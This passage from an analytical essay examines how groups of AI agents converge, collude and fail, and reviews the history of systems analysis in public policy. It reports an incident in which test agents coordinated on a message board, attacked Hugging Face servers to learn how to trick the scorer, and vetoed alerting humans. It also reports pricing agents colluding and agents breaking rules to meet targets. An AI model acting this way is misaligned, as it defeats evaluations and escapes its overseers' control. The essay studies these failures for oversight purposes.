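| It peaks at 1,500 agents, then falls because of congestion | Between about 761 and 2,610 |

The value of $\beta$ is also uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka fitted it to OpenAI's results for one, four and 16 agents that tried to exploit known software flaws, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. If nothing else in the example changes, the critical size then ranges from about 1,780 down to 88. The tests didn't measure whether agents could set up more agents, so even this range may be wrong.

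The equation is more useful for choosing which safeguards to try. If defenders raise the share of agents they remove from 10% to 15%, the group needs a 30% success rate, and the critical size rises from 463 to about 21,000. If they remove at least half, the group can't grow at any size. Faster detection could therefore help a great deal, especially since larger groups may be easier to notice, which the basic equation doesn't include.

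This is a forecast of growth that no one has yet observed, and experiments could refute it. But it assumes that every agent takes part in attempts to expand. An overseer could use it to estimate how quickly a group that aims to expand would grow, but not whether a group would adopt that aim.

### How groups of agents settle on a convention

Researchers have tested other models on groups of real AI agents. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used the naming game, which scientists have studied since the 1990s to understand how people come to share a word. They repeatedly paired agents at random from groups of 24. Each agent picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if their letters matched or lost 50 if they didn't. The agents remembered their last five rounds, but the prompt didn't mention a larger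 group.

Groups of agents running on each of the four language models tested ended up agreeing on one letter, within about 15 rounds for three of the models. The established theory had predicted this, and its curve closely matched the agents' progress towards agreement.

The same theory wrongly predicted that every letter would win equally often. Some letters won much more often than others, even in groups whose members had no significant preference at the start. When Llama 3.1 agents could choose only Q or M, they picked M 51% of the time in the first round, but their responses to failed matches differed between the letters. After playing M and then Q and failing to match both times, an agent chose M next 85% of the time, but after playing Q and then M with the same result, it chose Q only 45% of the time. Differences like this accumulated until the group favoured M.

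Flint Ashery's team also added agents that always used a rival letter. Earlier theory suggested that a minority of 10% to 40% could overturn a convention, and an experiment with people supported a figure of 25%. With AI agents, the share needed ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the language model and the letter. One group abandoned its convention without any of these added agents. The theory correctly predicted that tipping points would exist, but its estimates of where they lie were too unreliable to help protect a particular group.

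In *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025), Barrie and Törnberg object that language models were trained on text about such games and may just be reproducing the published results. They described the game to 14 models, and most identified it as a coordination game and answered that repeating a successful choice was best. In their *Reply* (2025), Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli report that every model they asked answered as if it were playing against one partner. If agents stuck to their first successful letter, different pairs would settle on different letters and the group would never agree.

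The objection weakens the agreement as evidence for the theory, because a model already exposed to the theory isn't an independent test of it. But the objection doesn't explain the uneven preferences, which the theory didn't predict. An overseer also has to deal with convergence among agents whether or not exposure to the theory caused it.

A follow-up, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025), measured how one agent responds to every possible memory, then used these measurements to simulate groups of many sizes. Asked to choose between the words "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Larger groups were more predictable, and above a certain size every group that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about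 10,000, depending on the choice. The simple naming game, which assumes fixed preferences, failed to predict many of these results. A more detailed mathematical model, which used the measured responses, accurately predicted what large groups would do.

### When agreement comes from luck or conformity

A company might ask several agents the same question and trust the answer if they agree. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) shows that this agreement can be luck. In Tanaka's model, an agent that hears another agent's word becomes somewhat more likely to use it, so one arbitrary choice can spread through the group by chance, as a gene can in a small population.

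Let $h$ be a slight bias towards one of two words, and let $\alpha$ be how far an agent moves towards each word it hears. The favoured word wins with a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-Nh/\alpha}}$$

If $h$ is 0.01 and $\alpha$ is 0.2, the favoured word wins about 60% of the time in a group of eight and almost always in a group of 800. Similarly, when GPT-4o agents had to choose between "Dog" and "Cat", the result varied from run to run in groups of eight, but groups of 800 consistently chose "Cat". A developer who tests small groups could therefore mistake a bias for random variation.

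Tanaka also forecast that the number of interactions a group needs to agree would grow with the square of its size, so doubling the group would quadruple the number. Groups of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 agents came close to this. Tanaka fitted $\alpha$ to the data, but the square relationship came from a theory in population genetics, so here a biological comparison produced a successful forecast.

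De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, borrowed a model from the physics of magnets. They showed each agent what all the others in its group supported, then asked it to choose between two opinions. Let $m$ be the margin between the two sides, from $-1$ when everyone rejects the first opinion to $1$ when everyone supports it. The agent picks the first opinion with probability

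$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\{1+\tanh[b(m+h)]\right\}$$

where $b$ is its tendency to conform and $h$ is now its own preference for the first opinion. If $b$ is 2 and $h$ is 0.2, the agent picks the opinion it prefers 69% of the time in an evenly divided group, but only 4% of the time if everyone else rejects it.

A group can remain stuck on the opinion its members would otherwise reject if $b$ is greater than 1 and

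$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{b}} - \tfrac{1}{b}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{b}}$$

When $b$ is 2, the right side is about 0.27, so a group with a preference of 0.2 can stay stuck, while one with a preference of 0.3 recovers.

De Marzo's team measured $b$ and $h$ for nine language models and 100 pairs of opinions. They then took 20 pairs for each model and started groups with 95% of the agents on the disfavoured side. The formula correctly distinguished the groups that stayed on that side from those that returned to the favoured one. It also predicted roughly how many stubborn agents were needed to change a group's opinion. In one case, 35 stubborn agents changed the opinion of 50 others, who kept the new opinion after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

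These forecasts are impressive, but "misalignment" here means only that a group settles on an opinion it wouldn't have reached if it had started evenly split. One of the pairs the agents chose between was cats and dogs. The agents also saw no arguments and gave no reasons, so agents that discuss evidence may behave differently.

De Marzo's team forecast a group's behaviour from how single agents respond to a majority, although they also write that some group phenomena "cannot be predicted from individual behavior alone". Flint and colleagues made similar forecasts from single agents' responses to different memories. A developer can therefore learn a lot about a group by giving one agent an invented history or majority, but asking the agent for its opinion in isolation isn't enough. Testing one agent with these invented scenarios takes much less computation than running thousands of agents.

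### Why different models make the same mistakes

Farmers who plant a single variety of potato can lose the whole crop to one disease. People who worry about an AI "monoculture" predict that organisations relying on the same few models will also fail together, and they often recommend using a wider range of models.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much models vary in their errors. They compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had guessed. In a larger test of 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

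The forecast was right about the danger, but a regulator who requires banks to buy their AI from different suppliers may gain little protection. On the first test, after adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often than models from different companies. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

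Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market with 20 employers, each of which interviews the quarter of applicants it ranks highest. If employers ranked applicants independently at random, only $0.75^{20} \approx 0.3\%$ of applicants would get no interviews. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since good judges should all reject an unqualified applicant. But when one model misjudges an applicant, the others are more likely to do so too, so applying to many employers helps that applicant less than it would if the models' errors were independent.

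Voting doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. The best single model was right on 90.5% of questions. A majority vote was right on only 84.3%, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4%.

Shared mistakes can also make errors spread faster when agents pass work to one another. A simple network model gives every link the same chance of passing on an error. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) instead makes this chance depend on how plausible the wrong answer already is to the receiving model. Suppose an agent makes mistakes in 10% of its summaries, and the next agent accepts 60% of the mistakes that are plausible to it and 10% of the others. Then 6% of the summaries pass on an error if all the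 mistakes are plausible to the next agent, compared with 1% if none are.

The network framing predicted that errors would spread, but its simplest version would not predict this sixfold difference. To estimate the difference, a developer needs to know both how the two models are connected and which mistakes they share.

### How rivals can keep prices high

Groups of agents can also cause harm even when none of them makes an error. *Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which language-model agents competing to sell goods learned to divide the market and keep prices above the competitive level without being told to collude.

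Long before AI agents existed, economists had a theory of how competing sellers can keep prices high. Suppose two sellers have no costs, and the price is £120 minus £1 for every unit they sell between them. If each sells the amount that earns it the most given what the other sells, each sells 40 and earns £1,600. If each sells only 30, the price rises to £60 and each earns £1,800. One of them could cheat by selling 45 and earn £2,025, which is £225 more. But if the other responds by going back to selling 40, the cheat loses at least £200 in every later round, so two rounds of retaliation are enough to outweigh the gain.

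This forecast comes from assuming that sellers pursue profit and expect their rivals to respond, neither of which follows from calling the market an ecosystem. The theory also suggests why an instruction not to collude may fail while collusion is still profitable. Pierucci and colleagues report that such instructions can fail when agents have this incentive, but that rules an outside system enforces as the agents trade can reduce collusion.

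### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026 and gave researchers a much larger group to study. Moltbook reported more than 1.5 million sign-ups by February 2, according to *Let There Be Claws* (2026). *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) reports over two million registered agents. The agents post, comment and vote, and some observers took the forum as a sign that AI agents were forming a society.

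The early studies mostly compare the forum with human social networks. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) finds that the number of interactions grows with network size at about the same rate as in human networks. But the agents cluster unusually, and the best-connected agents interact mainly with poorly connected ones. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) cites a finding that the top 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes, a much more unequal distribution than in human social and economic systems.

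*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) suggests that the forum may be a superficial imitation of human behaviour without sustained exchange, or that social behaviour among agents may take a form very different from ours. The number of registrations doesn't show whether the agents are socialising at all, because an agent that signs up may never hold a conversation.

Researchers mostly used the network framing to describe Moltbook after the fact rather than to predict what would happen there. They could have called the forum a complex network whether its votes were spread evenly or went to a handful of posts. The descriptions are useful as a baseline, but they don't explain what caused the patterns. The agents might vote for posts because they are already popular, or just because they appear at the top of the page.

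Pierucci's team built a small imitation of the forum to separate these causes. In it, they can change the number of likes that agents see and the order of the posts independently. If hiding the likes makes the votes spread out, the agents were probably following one another, and operators of such forums could weaken the effect by hiding likes. If only the order matters, operators should shuffle the posts instead.

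## Whether goals belong to single models or to groups

Agents on a forum can all vote for the same post without having a goal as a group. A football team does have a goal, and a spectator who knows the team is trying to score can predict a pass that the players' individual habits wouldn't explain. Much of the dispute about complexity framings is about which of these a group of AI agents resembles. If harmful goals belong to single models, developers should retrain those models. But if a group can have a goal that its members lack, it would need its own overseers even if every member passed its safety tests.

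### When a group counts as one agent

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, propose that a group is a collective agent if people can predict its behaviour by treating it as one agent with a goal. This extends Dennett's intentional stance from single systems to groups. The members don't need a leader or the same aims.

The test compares a detailed model, in which each member is a separate agent, with a simple one in which the group is a single agent. Suppose someone makes a change $y$ to the members or their surroundings. Let $\omega$ translate the change into the terms of the simple model, and let $\tau$ translate the results $V$. The simple model is valid if

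$$P(\tau(V) \mid y) = P^*(V^* \mid \omega(y))$$

for every change that the translation covers, where the stars mark the simple model. It isn't enough for the simple model to fit what the group has already done. Both models have to give the same forecast after a change.

Jørgensen and colleagues apply this to the learning systems with an "actor" and a "critic" that Kenton's team had described both as two agents and as one. Suppose a warehouse robot can take two routes, with a real reward of 3 for going left and 5 for going right. The critic learns to predict these rewards accurately, and the actor picks the route with the higher prediction, so the robot goes right. Neither part aims at the real reward. But if a worker moves a shelf and this raises the reward for going left to 7, the critic revises its prediction and the actor goes left, as a single agent seeking the real reward would.

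Kenton's team had given no argument for describing the actor and critic as one agent. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this description is valid for a simple system that makes one decision. Their proof solves the puzzle of why the whole system seems to have an incentive to influence the world when separate analyses of the actor and critic suggest that neither has one.

But the one-agent description leaves out the critic. If an engineer freezes the critic's predictions at 3 and 5 before the shelf moves, the robot will keep going right, but anyone relying on the one-agent description will expect it to go left. Which level of description to use therefore depends partly on what an overseer plans to change.

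### Goals that explain nothing

As Dennett's lectern example showed, people can find a goal to fit almost anything. Jørgensen and colleagues consider the extreme case of an agent that doesn't care what happens, for which every action is equally rational. Attributing this constant goal to something produces no false predictions, but no informative ones either. They call something a non-trivial agent only if it also changes its rule for choosing actions in response to at least one change elsewhere in the system.

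Under this requirement, some groups provably can't be agents. Suppose a shop has ten programs that set prices, and each follows a fixed rule no matter what customers or the other programs do. However many such programs the shop adds, they won't form a non-trivial agent.

The proof assumes that the description of the group keeps all the information its members use. If the programs charge £10 on weekdays and £12 at weekends, a researcher who leaves out the day will see the average price rise whenever a test includes a larger share of weekend days. The programs will seem to be adapting when they aren't.

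Language models are harder to classify because their parameters are usually fixed during use, but a message can change how they behave for the rest of a task. The result rules out agency in these models only if researchers treat the message as an input to a fixed rule rather than a change to the rule.

Jørgensen and colleagues also measured collective agency in simulated elections. Five countries with a total of 1,000 citizens vote on how much to pollute. Citizens differ in how much they gain from their own country's pollution and how much they suffer from the world's total. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and calculated the resulting votes. They then tried to predict these results by treating each country as one agent with preferences. They compared these predictions with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay at its original level.

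| Voting rule | Error when each country is one agent | Error when nothing changes | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens report how much they value each outcome and pay for the losses their votes cause others | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% |
| The country adopts the median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% |
| A randomly chosen citizen decides | 5.077 | 4.645 | −9.3% |

The citizens pursue their own goals under all three rules, but only two of the rules make a country behave much like one agent. This suggests that whoever sets the rules for a group of AI agents can make a collective agent more or less likely. The negative figure is less informative than the other two because the researchers assumed a particular form for each country's preferences, and another form might predict better. But no goal attributed to the country could predict which citizen it will draw at random.

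### How far single models pursue goals

A beginner who concentrates on a chess game may be trying harder to win than a bored grandmaster who beats them. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore separate effort from skill. They measure how far a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{R - R_0}{R_{\max} - R_0}$$

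Here $R$ is the model's average result, $R_0$ is the average result of acting at random, and $R_{\max}$ is the best average result that a model with the same abilities could achieve. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of five blocks. Random choices give an average height of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities would give 17 cm. If the model's towers average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

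The researchers estimated $R_{\max}$ by testing each ability separately. In one test, the model estimated a block's height from noisy measurements and could take as many as it liked. All eight models took fewer measurements when this was only a step in a larger task, and most of them then built worse towers than they could have. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped, but it still performed below its ability.

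The models kept roughly the same ranking across four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a single model. But the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that takes too few measurements may be following another goal its developers trained into it, such as finishing quickly. The tests also date from spring 2025, and developers now worry about agents that try too hard as well as those that give up early.

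In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents*, Li, Fung and colleagues (2025) give agents harmless instructions and a performance target, and look for cases in which an agent understands a rule but breaks it to improve its result. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) measures rule violations by persistent agents in realistic work environments.

A violation doesn't show that an agent broke the rule to meet the target, since it may have lost track of the rule. Testers could check by repeating the task with the target already met. If the agent breaks the rule in 30 of 100 runs when doing so helps meet the target and in 5 of 100 when it doesn't, most of the 30 violations were probably attempts to meet the target.

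The problem Karnofsky described makes good behaviour harder to interpret. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as models improve.

### Consistent and inconsistent failure

An agent that breaks a rule in 30 of 100 runs also obeys it in the other 70. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether AI failures mostly come from consistent pursuit of the wrong goal or from behaviour that serves no goal at all. They gave models each question or task at least 30 times and divided the error into two parts:

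$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from one another. The researchers call variance's share of the error "error-incoherence". In coding tasks, for example, a model's program either passes a given test or fails it. If it passes in a proportion $p$ of the runs, then

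$$1-p = (1-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

When $p$ is 0.1, the squared bias is 0.81 and the variance is 0.09, so 10% of the error is inconsistent. When $p$ is 0.9, the squared bias is 0.01 and the variance is still 0.09, so 90% of the error is inconsistent.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on exam questions, coding tasks and questions about safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their errors that was inconsistent. This might have happened only because hard questions take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were right about as often as the shorter ones, but their errors were more inconsistent.

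The effect of size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models' errors were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones. The researchers also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, they got better at identifying where to go more quickly than they got better at reaching it reliably.

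Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are likely to resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objects that the paper doesn't use "incoherence" in its ordinary sense. A model with a tiny bias and a slightly larger variance counts as very incoherent, although it hardly ever fails. In the coding example, the inconsistent share of the error on a single test equals the pass rate $p$, so a model that passes 99% of the time is 99% "incoherent". Incoherence describes the kind of errors that remain, but doesn't measure how many there are or how much harm they do.

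RobertM also argues that the small networks missed the lowest point because they couldn't reach it, so their errors aren't evidence of what a capable system would aim for. In a comment on the post, one of the researchers conceded that the word had caused confusion and that the accompanying blog post was partly sloppy. But the researcher defended the finding about long tasks, and argued that a model's wrong goals are less dangerous if they differ between copies and over time.

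The finding about long tasks holds up better than the one about model size, though its cause is uncertain. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long argument can make more answers to a question look plausible than a short one can. The pattern would then come from the questions rather than the models. Whatever the cause, an overseer should expect more varied mistakes on long tasks, but shortening a model's reasoning might not make it more consistent.

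*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that inconsistent errors have several causes that need different remedies. A larger gap is that Hägele and colleagues used tasks with known right answers, so, as they acknowledge, their results provide little evidence about open-ended or hidden goals. They also worry that when developers train a model towards the wrong objective, consistent errors will come to dominate as the model improves.

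Even if single models fail inconsistently, a group of them may not. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers from o4-mini reduced the variance in proportion to the number of answers and left the bias unchanged. Averaging nine answers would cut a variance of 0.09 to 0.01. Agents that share their discoveries can do even better, because the whole group benefits from one success. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is

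$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%$$

### Agents that were meant to work alone

In July 2026 OpenAI had tens of thousands of agents work independently on a very difficult cybersecurity test. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* reports that about 1,200 of them found one another on a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

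The research organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' messages and written reasoning from July 7 to 13. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), the agents most often joined the attack to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it. Other agents wanted solutions to their own tasks or resources for the group. Most of the activity came from a single internal OpenAI model, which the investigators called "highly persistent".

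*The Hermon Moment* (Grinbaum, 2026) focuses more on the social order that the agents created. They developed signals for claiming a task, pausing work and vetoing an action. Some became coordinators and others recruiters. When an agent was running out of computing budget, it could hand its work to a successor, so projects outlasted the agents that started them.

These conventions then influenced the agents' decisions. One agent promised to take part in an experiment that could have ended its own run, reasoning that "We should obey collective". It later tried to delay, but went ahead after another agent reminded it of its promise. Grinbaum calls this pattern self-transcendence, in which a group produces an order that its members then treat as if it came from outside. A queue, for example, exists only because people stand in it, but someone who arrives late feels obliged to go to the back.

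Grinbaum calls the resulting entity "the Board", to distinguish it from the message board software. The Board had authority only in that agents treated its demands as reasons to act. It wasn't a responsible person, because its membership kept changing and it had no settled way to make decisions or answer for them.

Grinbaum's paper takes its title from an ancient Jewish story in which two hundred angels agree to commit a sin. Their leader fears that the others will back out and leave one angel to take the punishment, so they swear an oath on Mount Hermon. Grinbaum found no such oath in the investigators' account of the agents. The group formed through thousands of small acts, such as answering a request or copying a signal. People can't follow 70,000 messages, so they turn the process into a story with a beginning and a main character. Journalists were soon writing about a "swarm" and a "hive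 mind". Grinbaum warns that once a collective becomes the villain of the story, the people who designed and supervised the agents may receive less scrutiny.

### What each reading explains

An investigator who looks for goals in single models would begin with the reasons the agents gave. Most of the activity came from one persistent model, and many of its copies were trying to do well on a test they thought they couldn't pass honestly. The obvious remedy is to train the model to stop and report that it is stuck.

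This reading doesn't easily explain why some agents risked their own runs to help others. One of them wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." That explains why the agent had little to lose, but not why it tried to help. Training may explain that. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May. If training rewarded runs in which the boards helped, the individual model may have learned a tendency to join and support groups.

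The network reading starts from the message board and explains how an idea could reach hundreds of agents within hours. It supports closing or monitoring such channels. It also fits Crawley and Tanaka's model, in which agents can succeed more often in larger groups, though the group's aim is a given in that model. The reading doesn't explain why the agents used the board to cheat. They could have used it to agree that somebody should tell OpenAI, but Axios reports that only a handful considered alerting the company and none did. Agents with different training might have used the same board very differently.

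Grinbaum's reading explains why an agent kept a promise it had tried to escape, and why work continued after a coordinator had gone. It also explains why an agent that proposed contacting a real person obeyed when another agent vetoed the plan. An overseer who thinks only about goals and connections might not notice that group norms can both spread misconduct and limit it.

But Grinbaum doesn't estimate how much the norms changed what the agents did, and some agents ignored them. An agent's written reasoning also may not reveal the cause of its behaviour. Grinbaum accepts that nobody knows how representative the quoted exchanges are, because investigators relied on AI systems to find them. The name "the Board" is also risky because it gives a loose and changing group the kind of identity that Grinbaum warns journalists about.

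None of the three readings excuses OpenAI. People at the company trained the model, set the test and were responsible for keeping the agents apart, whether the harmful goal belonged to one model or to hundreds of copies acting together.

### Observations that would favour one level

The Board's norms don't show that it passes the test Jørgensen and colleagues propose. The tenants of an office building may have a rota, a caretaker and strict noise rules without pursuing any goal together. To find out whether the agents formed a collective agent, researchers would have to change something and see whether one group goal predicts what happens next. They could do this with new groups in an environment that has no connection to real systems.

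| Change | Result that favours single models | Result that favours the group |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the message board | Agents working alone attack simulated outside systems about as often | Attacks become rare |
| Tell one member that it has already passed its test | It stops helping the others | It keeps working for them |
| Gradually replace the members with a different model | The group's projects end as the original members leave | The new members take over the projects |
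| Start 30 new groups with the same model and test | The groups pursue whatever agents working alone pursue | Most groups settle on an aim that agents working alone rarely have |
| Offer the group an easier way to trick the scorer | Agents switch or carry on according to their own tasks | The group redirects its members as one goal would predict |

The last experiment comes closest to the formal test. Before each change, researchers could make one forecast from a single group goal and another from each agent's task and instructions, then compare the errors as Jørgensen and colleagues did for the voting rules. Overseers have good reason to use the group goal if forecasts based on it are about as accurate and need much less information, but attributing a goal to the group adds nothing if those forecasts are no better than assuming that nothing will change.

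A mixed result is quite possible, because agents might join a group for their own purposes and later continue for the group's. In that case, the group's goal should predict their behavior poorly in the first few hours and better once they have roles and commitments. Overseers could then intervene during the early exchanges, before members start holding one another to their promises.

Removing the message board is the easiest of these experiments to run, but its result is also the easiest to misread. The board carried technical information as well as requests and promises, so attacks might become rare only because agents working alone don't know enough. Researchers should also test a lone agent that has everything the group learned but none of the social messages. If it attacks, agents working alone already had the goal and lacked only the knowledge. If it returns to its own task, the requests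 and promises probably mattered, and retraining the model on solitary tasks might not prevent the next attack.

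## How systems thinking has fared in public policy

Experiments on groups of AI agents are recent, but governments have treated crime, cities, factories and banks as systems since the 1960s. The results give some idea of what happens when officials have to base decisions on a description of a whole system.

### Rocket engineers and social problems

In 1964 California's governor, Edmund Brown, asked the state's aerospace companies for help with crime, waste, transport and government records. He also wanted new work for their engineers, because he expected defence and aerospace jobs to disappear. The companies used systems analysis, a method that had grown out of military research in the Second World War. It compares the costs and effects of possible decisions, usually with a model of how the parts of a problem interact.

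The sociologist Ida Hoos, who observed the studies at first hand, reports in *A Critique on the Application of Systems Analysis to Social Problems* (1967) that the state gave an aerospace company six months to work out how to cope with crime. Some engineers received titles such as "demography specialist" in subjects they had, at best, minored in. Sanitary engineers could handle parts of waste management with confidence, but elsewhere many recommendations were common sense and owed nothing to the analysis.

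Hoos (1968), in *Systems Analysis as a Technique for Solving Social Problems*, blames the method as well as the staff. Engineers can agree on what a radar network is for and check whether it works. Administrators, recipients and politicians see welfare differently, and nobody can say when its problems are over. The analyst also has to decide whose gains and losses count. A new road might save 10,000 commuters ten minutes a day but force 200 families to move. A computer can add up the minutes, but someone has to judge how much the homes matter to decide whether the road is worthwhile.

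Nobody had much reason to correct mistakes. Contractors wanted follow-on contracts, and the consultants who checked their work hoped for similar contracts. Agencies withheld most final reports because criticism would have embarrassed the officials who paid for them.

Hoos observed only a few studies and didn't measure their results, and in 1967 she still thought poor workmanship might be the problem. Her 1972 book, *Systems Analysis in Public Policy*, was harsher and concluded that the techniques were unsuited to problems that are "essentially human and social". Graham Mathieson, who introduces a reprinted chapter in *Futurology and the future of systems analysis*, finds many good insights in the chapter but says that its tone is polemical and its second half has few references.

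Quade, a practitioner, accepted part of the criticism in *The Systems Approach and Public Policy* (1969). He explained that the approach had worked in commerce, industry and defence because the problems there were limited and somebody was in charge. A company testing its own AI model is in a similar position, unlike a government overseeing a whole industry.

The planner Douglass Lee reviewed the large computer models of cities that American planners had built, and concluded in 1973 that the models had achieved none of their goals. They needed enormous amounts of data but were too coarse to help with particular decisions. Lee thought that for every purpose the models were meant to serve, planners could find a cheaper way to get the information or a more useful question to ask. He advised planners to start from a specific policy problem and build the simplest model that could help with it.

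### Borrowed mathematics and hidden politics

The philosopher Berlinski (1976), in *On Systems Analysis*, accused Wiener, Forrester and others of abusing mathematics in the social sciences. Le Moigne (1978), in a hostile review titled *Note de lecture sur « On systems analysis »*, reduces the book's argument to a dilemma. The analyst either claims that a theorem applies to society when it doesn't, or stretches the theorem until it is no longer mathematics. For example, somebody might cite a theorem about stable equations to show that a city will recover from a recession, but the theorem gives no support unless the city obeys those equations.

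Le Moigne replies that this is unfair to writers who never claimed mathematical proof, and that mathematics isn't the only kind of rigour. He is right, but the dilemma still applies to anyone who cites a theorem as authority without checking its assumptions, such as someone who cites Ashby's law of requisite variety without estimating how many ways an AI system can go wrong.

Robert Lilienfeld criticized systems theory on political grounds in 1978, concluding that it had succeeded in limited areas but failed on complex social problems, and that it had become an ideology instead of a set of workable techniques. According to Hammond (1997), in *Ecology and Ideology in the General Systems Community*, the charge is that experts who say they serve the whole system are securing a privileged role for themselves in running it.

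Hammond objects that the movement was more varied than this. The economist Kenneth Boulding, one of its founders, asked how the people could control the specialist and was "suspicious of the man with the blueprint". Later systems thinkers, such as Russell Ackoff, wanted everyone affected by a decision to help make it. This shows that many of them didn't want experts to rule, but not that their methods worked better.

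### Urban Dynamics

Jay Forrester, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began modelling cities in 1968 after talking to a former mayor of Boston. His model, published as *Urban Dynamics* in 1969, tracked businesses, housing and three classes of worker. Forrester assumed that as buildings age, businesses in them employ fewer people, while houses fill with more people on lower incomes. In the model, cheap housing then attracts more people than the city has jobs for.

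In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems*, Forrester (1971) used a model to test four ways of helping poor cities: job creation, training, federal aid and low-cost housing. In the model, they ranged from useless to harmful. Forrester instead recommended clearing some of the cheapest housing to make room for employers.

This result depends heavily on the area the model covers. Suppose a city has 1,000 workers and 700 jobs. It demolishes the homes of 200 workers, who move to the suburbs, and new businesses on the land create 50 jobs. The city now has $750/800 \approx 94\%$ as many jobs as workers, up from 70%. But the region has gained only 50 jobs, and 200 workers have lost their homes. Forrester himself wrote that urban programmes succeed only if they eventually raise the quality of life in the whole country, which a model of one city can't show.

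*A Systemic Shift*, a history that draws on Forrester's archive, points out that he left out the suburbs and gave no sources for his assumptions. One assumption was that the cheapest housing normally lasts 50 years, so that 2% of it disappears each year.

In 1972 the federal housing department gave Forrester's group about $210,000 to test the model, partly in Lowell, a declining Massachusetts mill town. Alfeld reports in *Urban dynamics* that a company then offered Lowell's school board an empty factory at a bargain price, but the board refused because the city needed the site for jobs. Six months later, Wang Industries bought the building and moved 1,000 jobs there.

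Alfeld, who directed the programme, is sure that the model helped, but other things also influenced the city, and nobody knows what the board would have done without the advice. The department's expert committee rejected relationships that had no published evidence. Alfeld complains that its members had no time or desire to learn the method, and they couldn't run the model themselves. The department never extended the contract.

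Alfeld had a better reception in Concord, a wealthy town whose residents wanted to limit growth. After working through some simple models with him, they persuaded the town to buy building land along scenic roads and restrict new utilities. Between 1970 and 1990 the population rose only from 15,000 to 16,500, as the residents had wanted, but newcomers had to pay much more for a home. The price of a three-bedroom house rose from $42,500 to more than $300,000 over the same period.

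### The Limits to Growth

Forrester next modelled the world for the Club of Rome, a group of business leaders and scientists. His colleagues, led by Donella and Dennis Meadows, developed a larger version for *The Limits to Growth* (1972), linking population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In the model, if past trends continued, industry and population would grow until some time in the twenty-first century and then collapse. The book called for an end to growth in both.

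Part of the argument is simple arithmetic. If reserves of a metal would last $s$ years at today's rate of use, but use grows by a fraction $g$ each year, they last

$$T = \frac{\ln(1+gs)}{g}$$

years. The book's example was chromium, with reserves for 420 years and use growing by 2.6% a year. The formula gives about 95 years. Finding five times as much chromium would extend this only to about 154 years.

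The economist William Nordhaus attacked Forrester's version in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data". He objected that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from evidence and had left out technical progress and the effect of prices. If chromium becomes expensive, manufacturers use less of it or switch to something else. If this stops use from growing, the reserves last 420 years after all. Bardi, a defender of *The Limits to Growth*, says the attack was clearly aimed at that book too.

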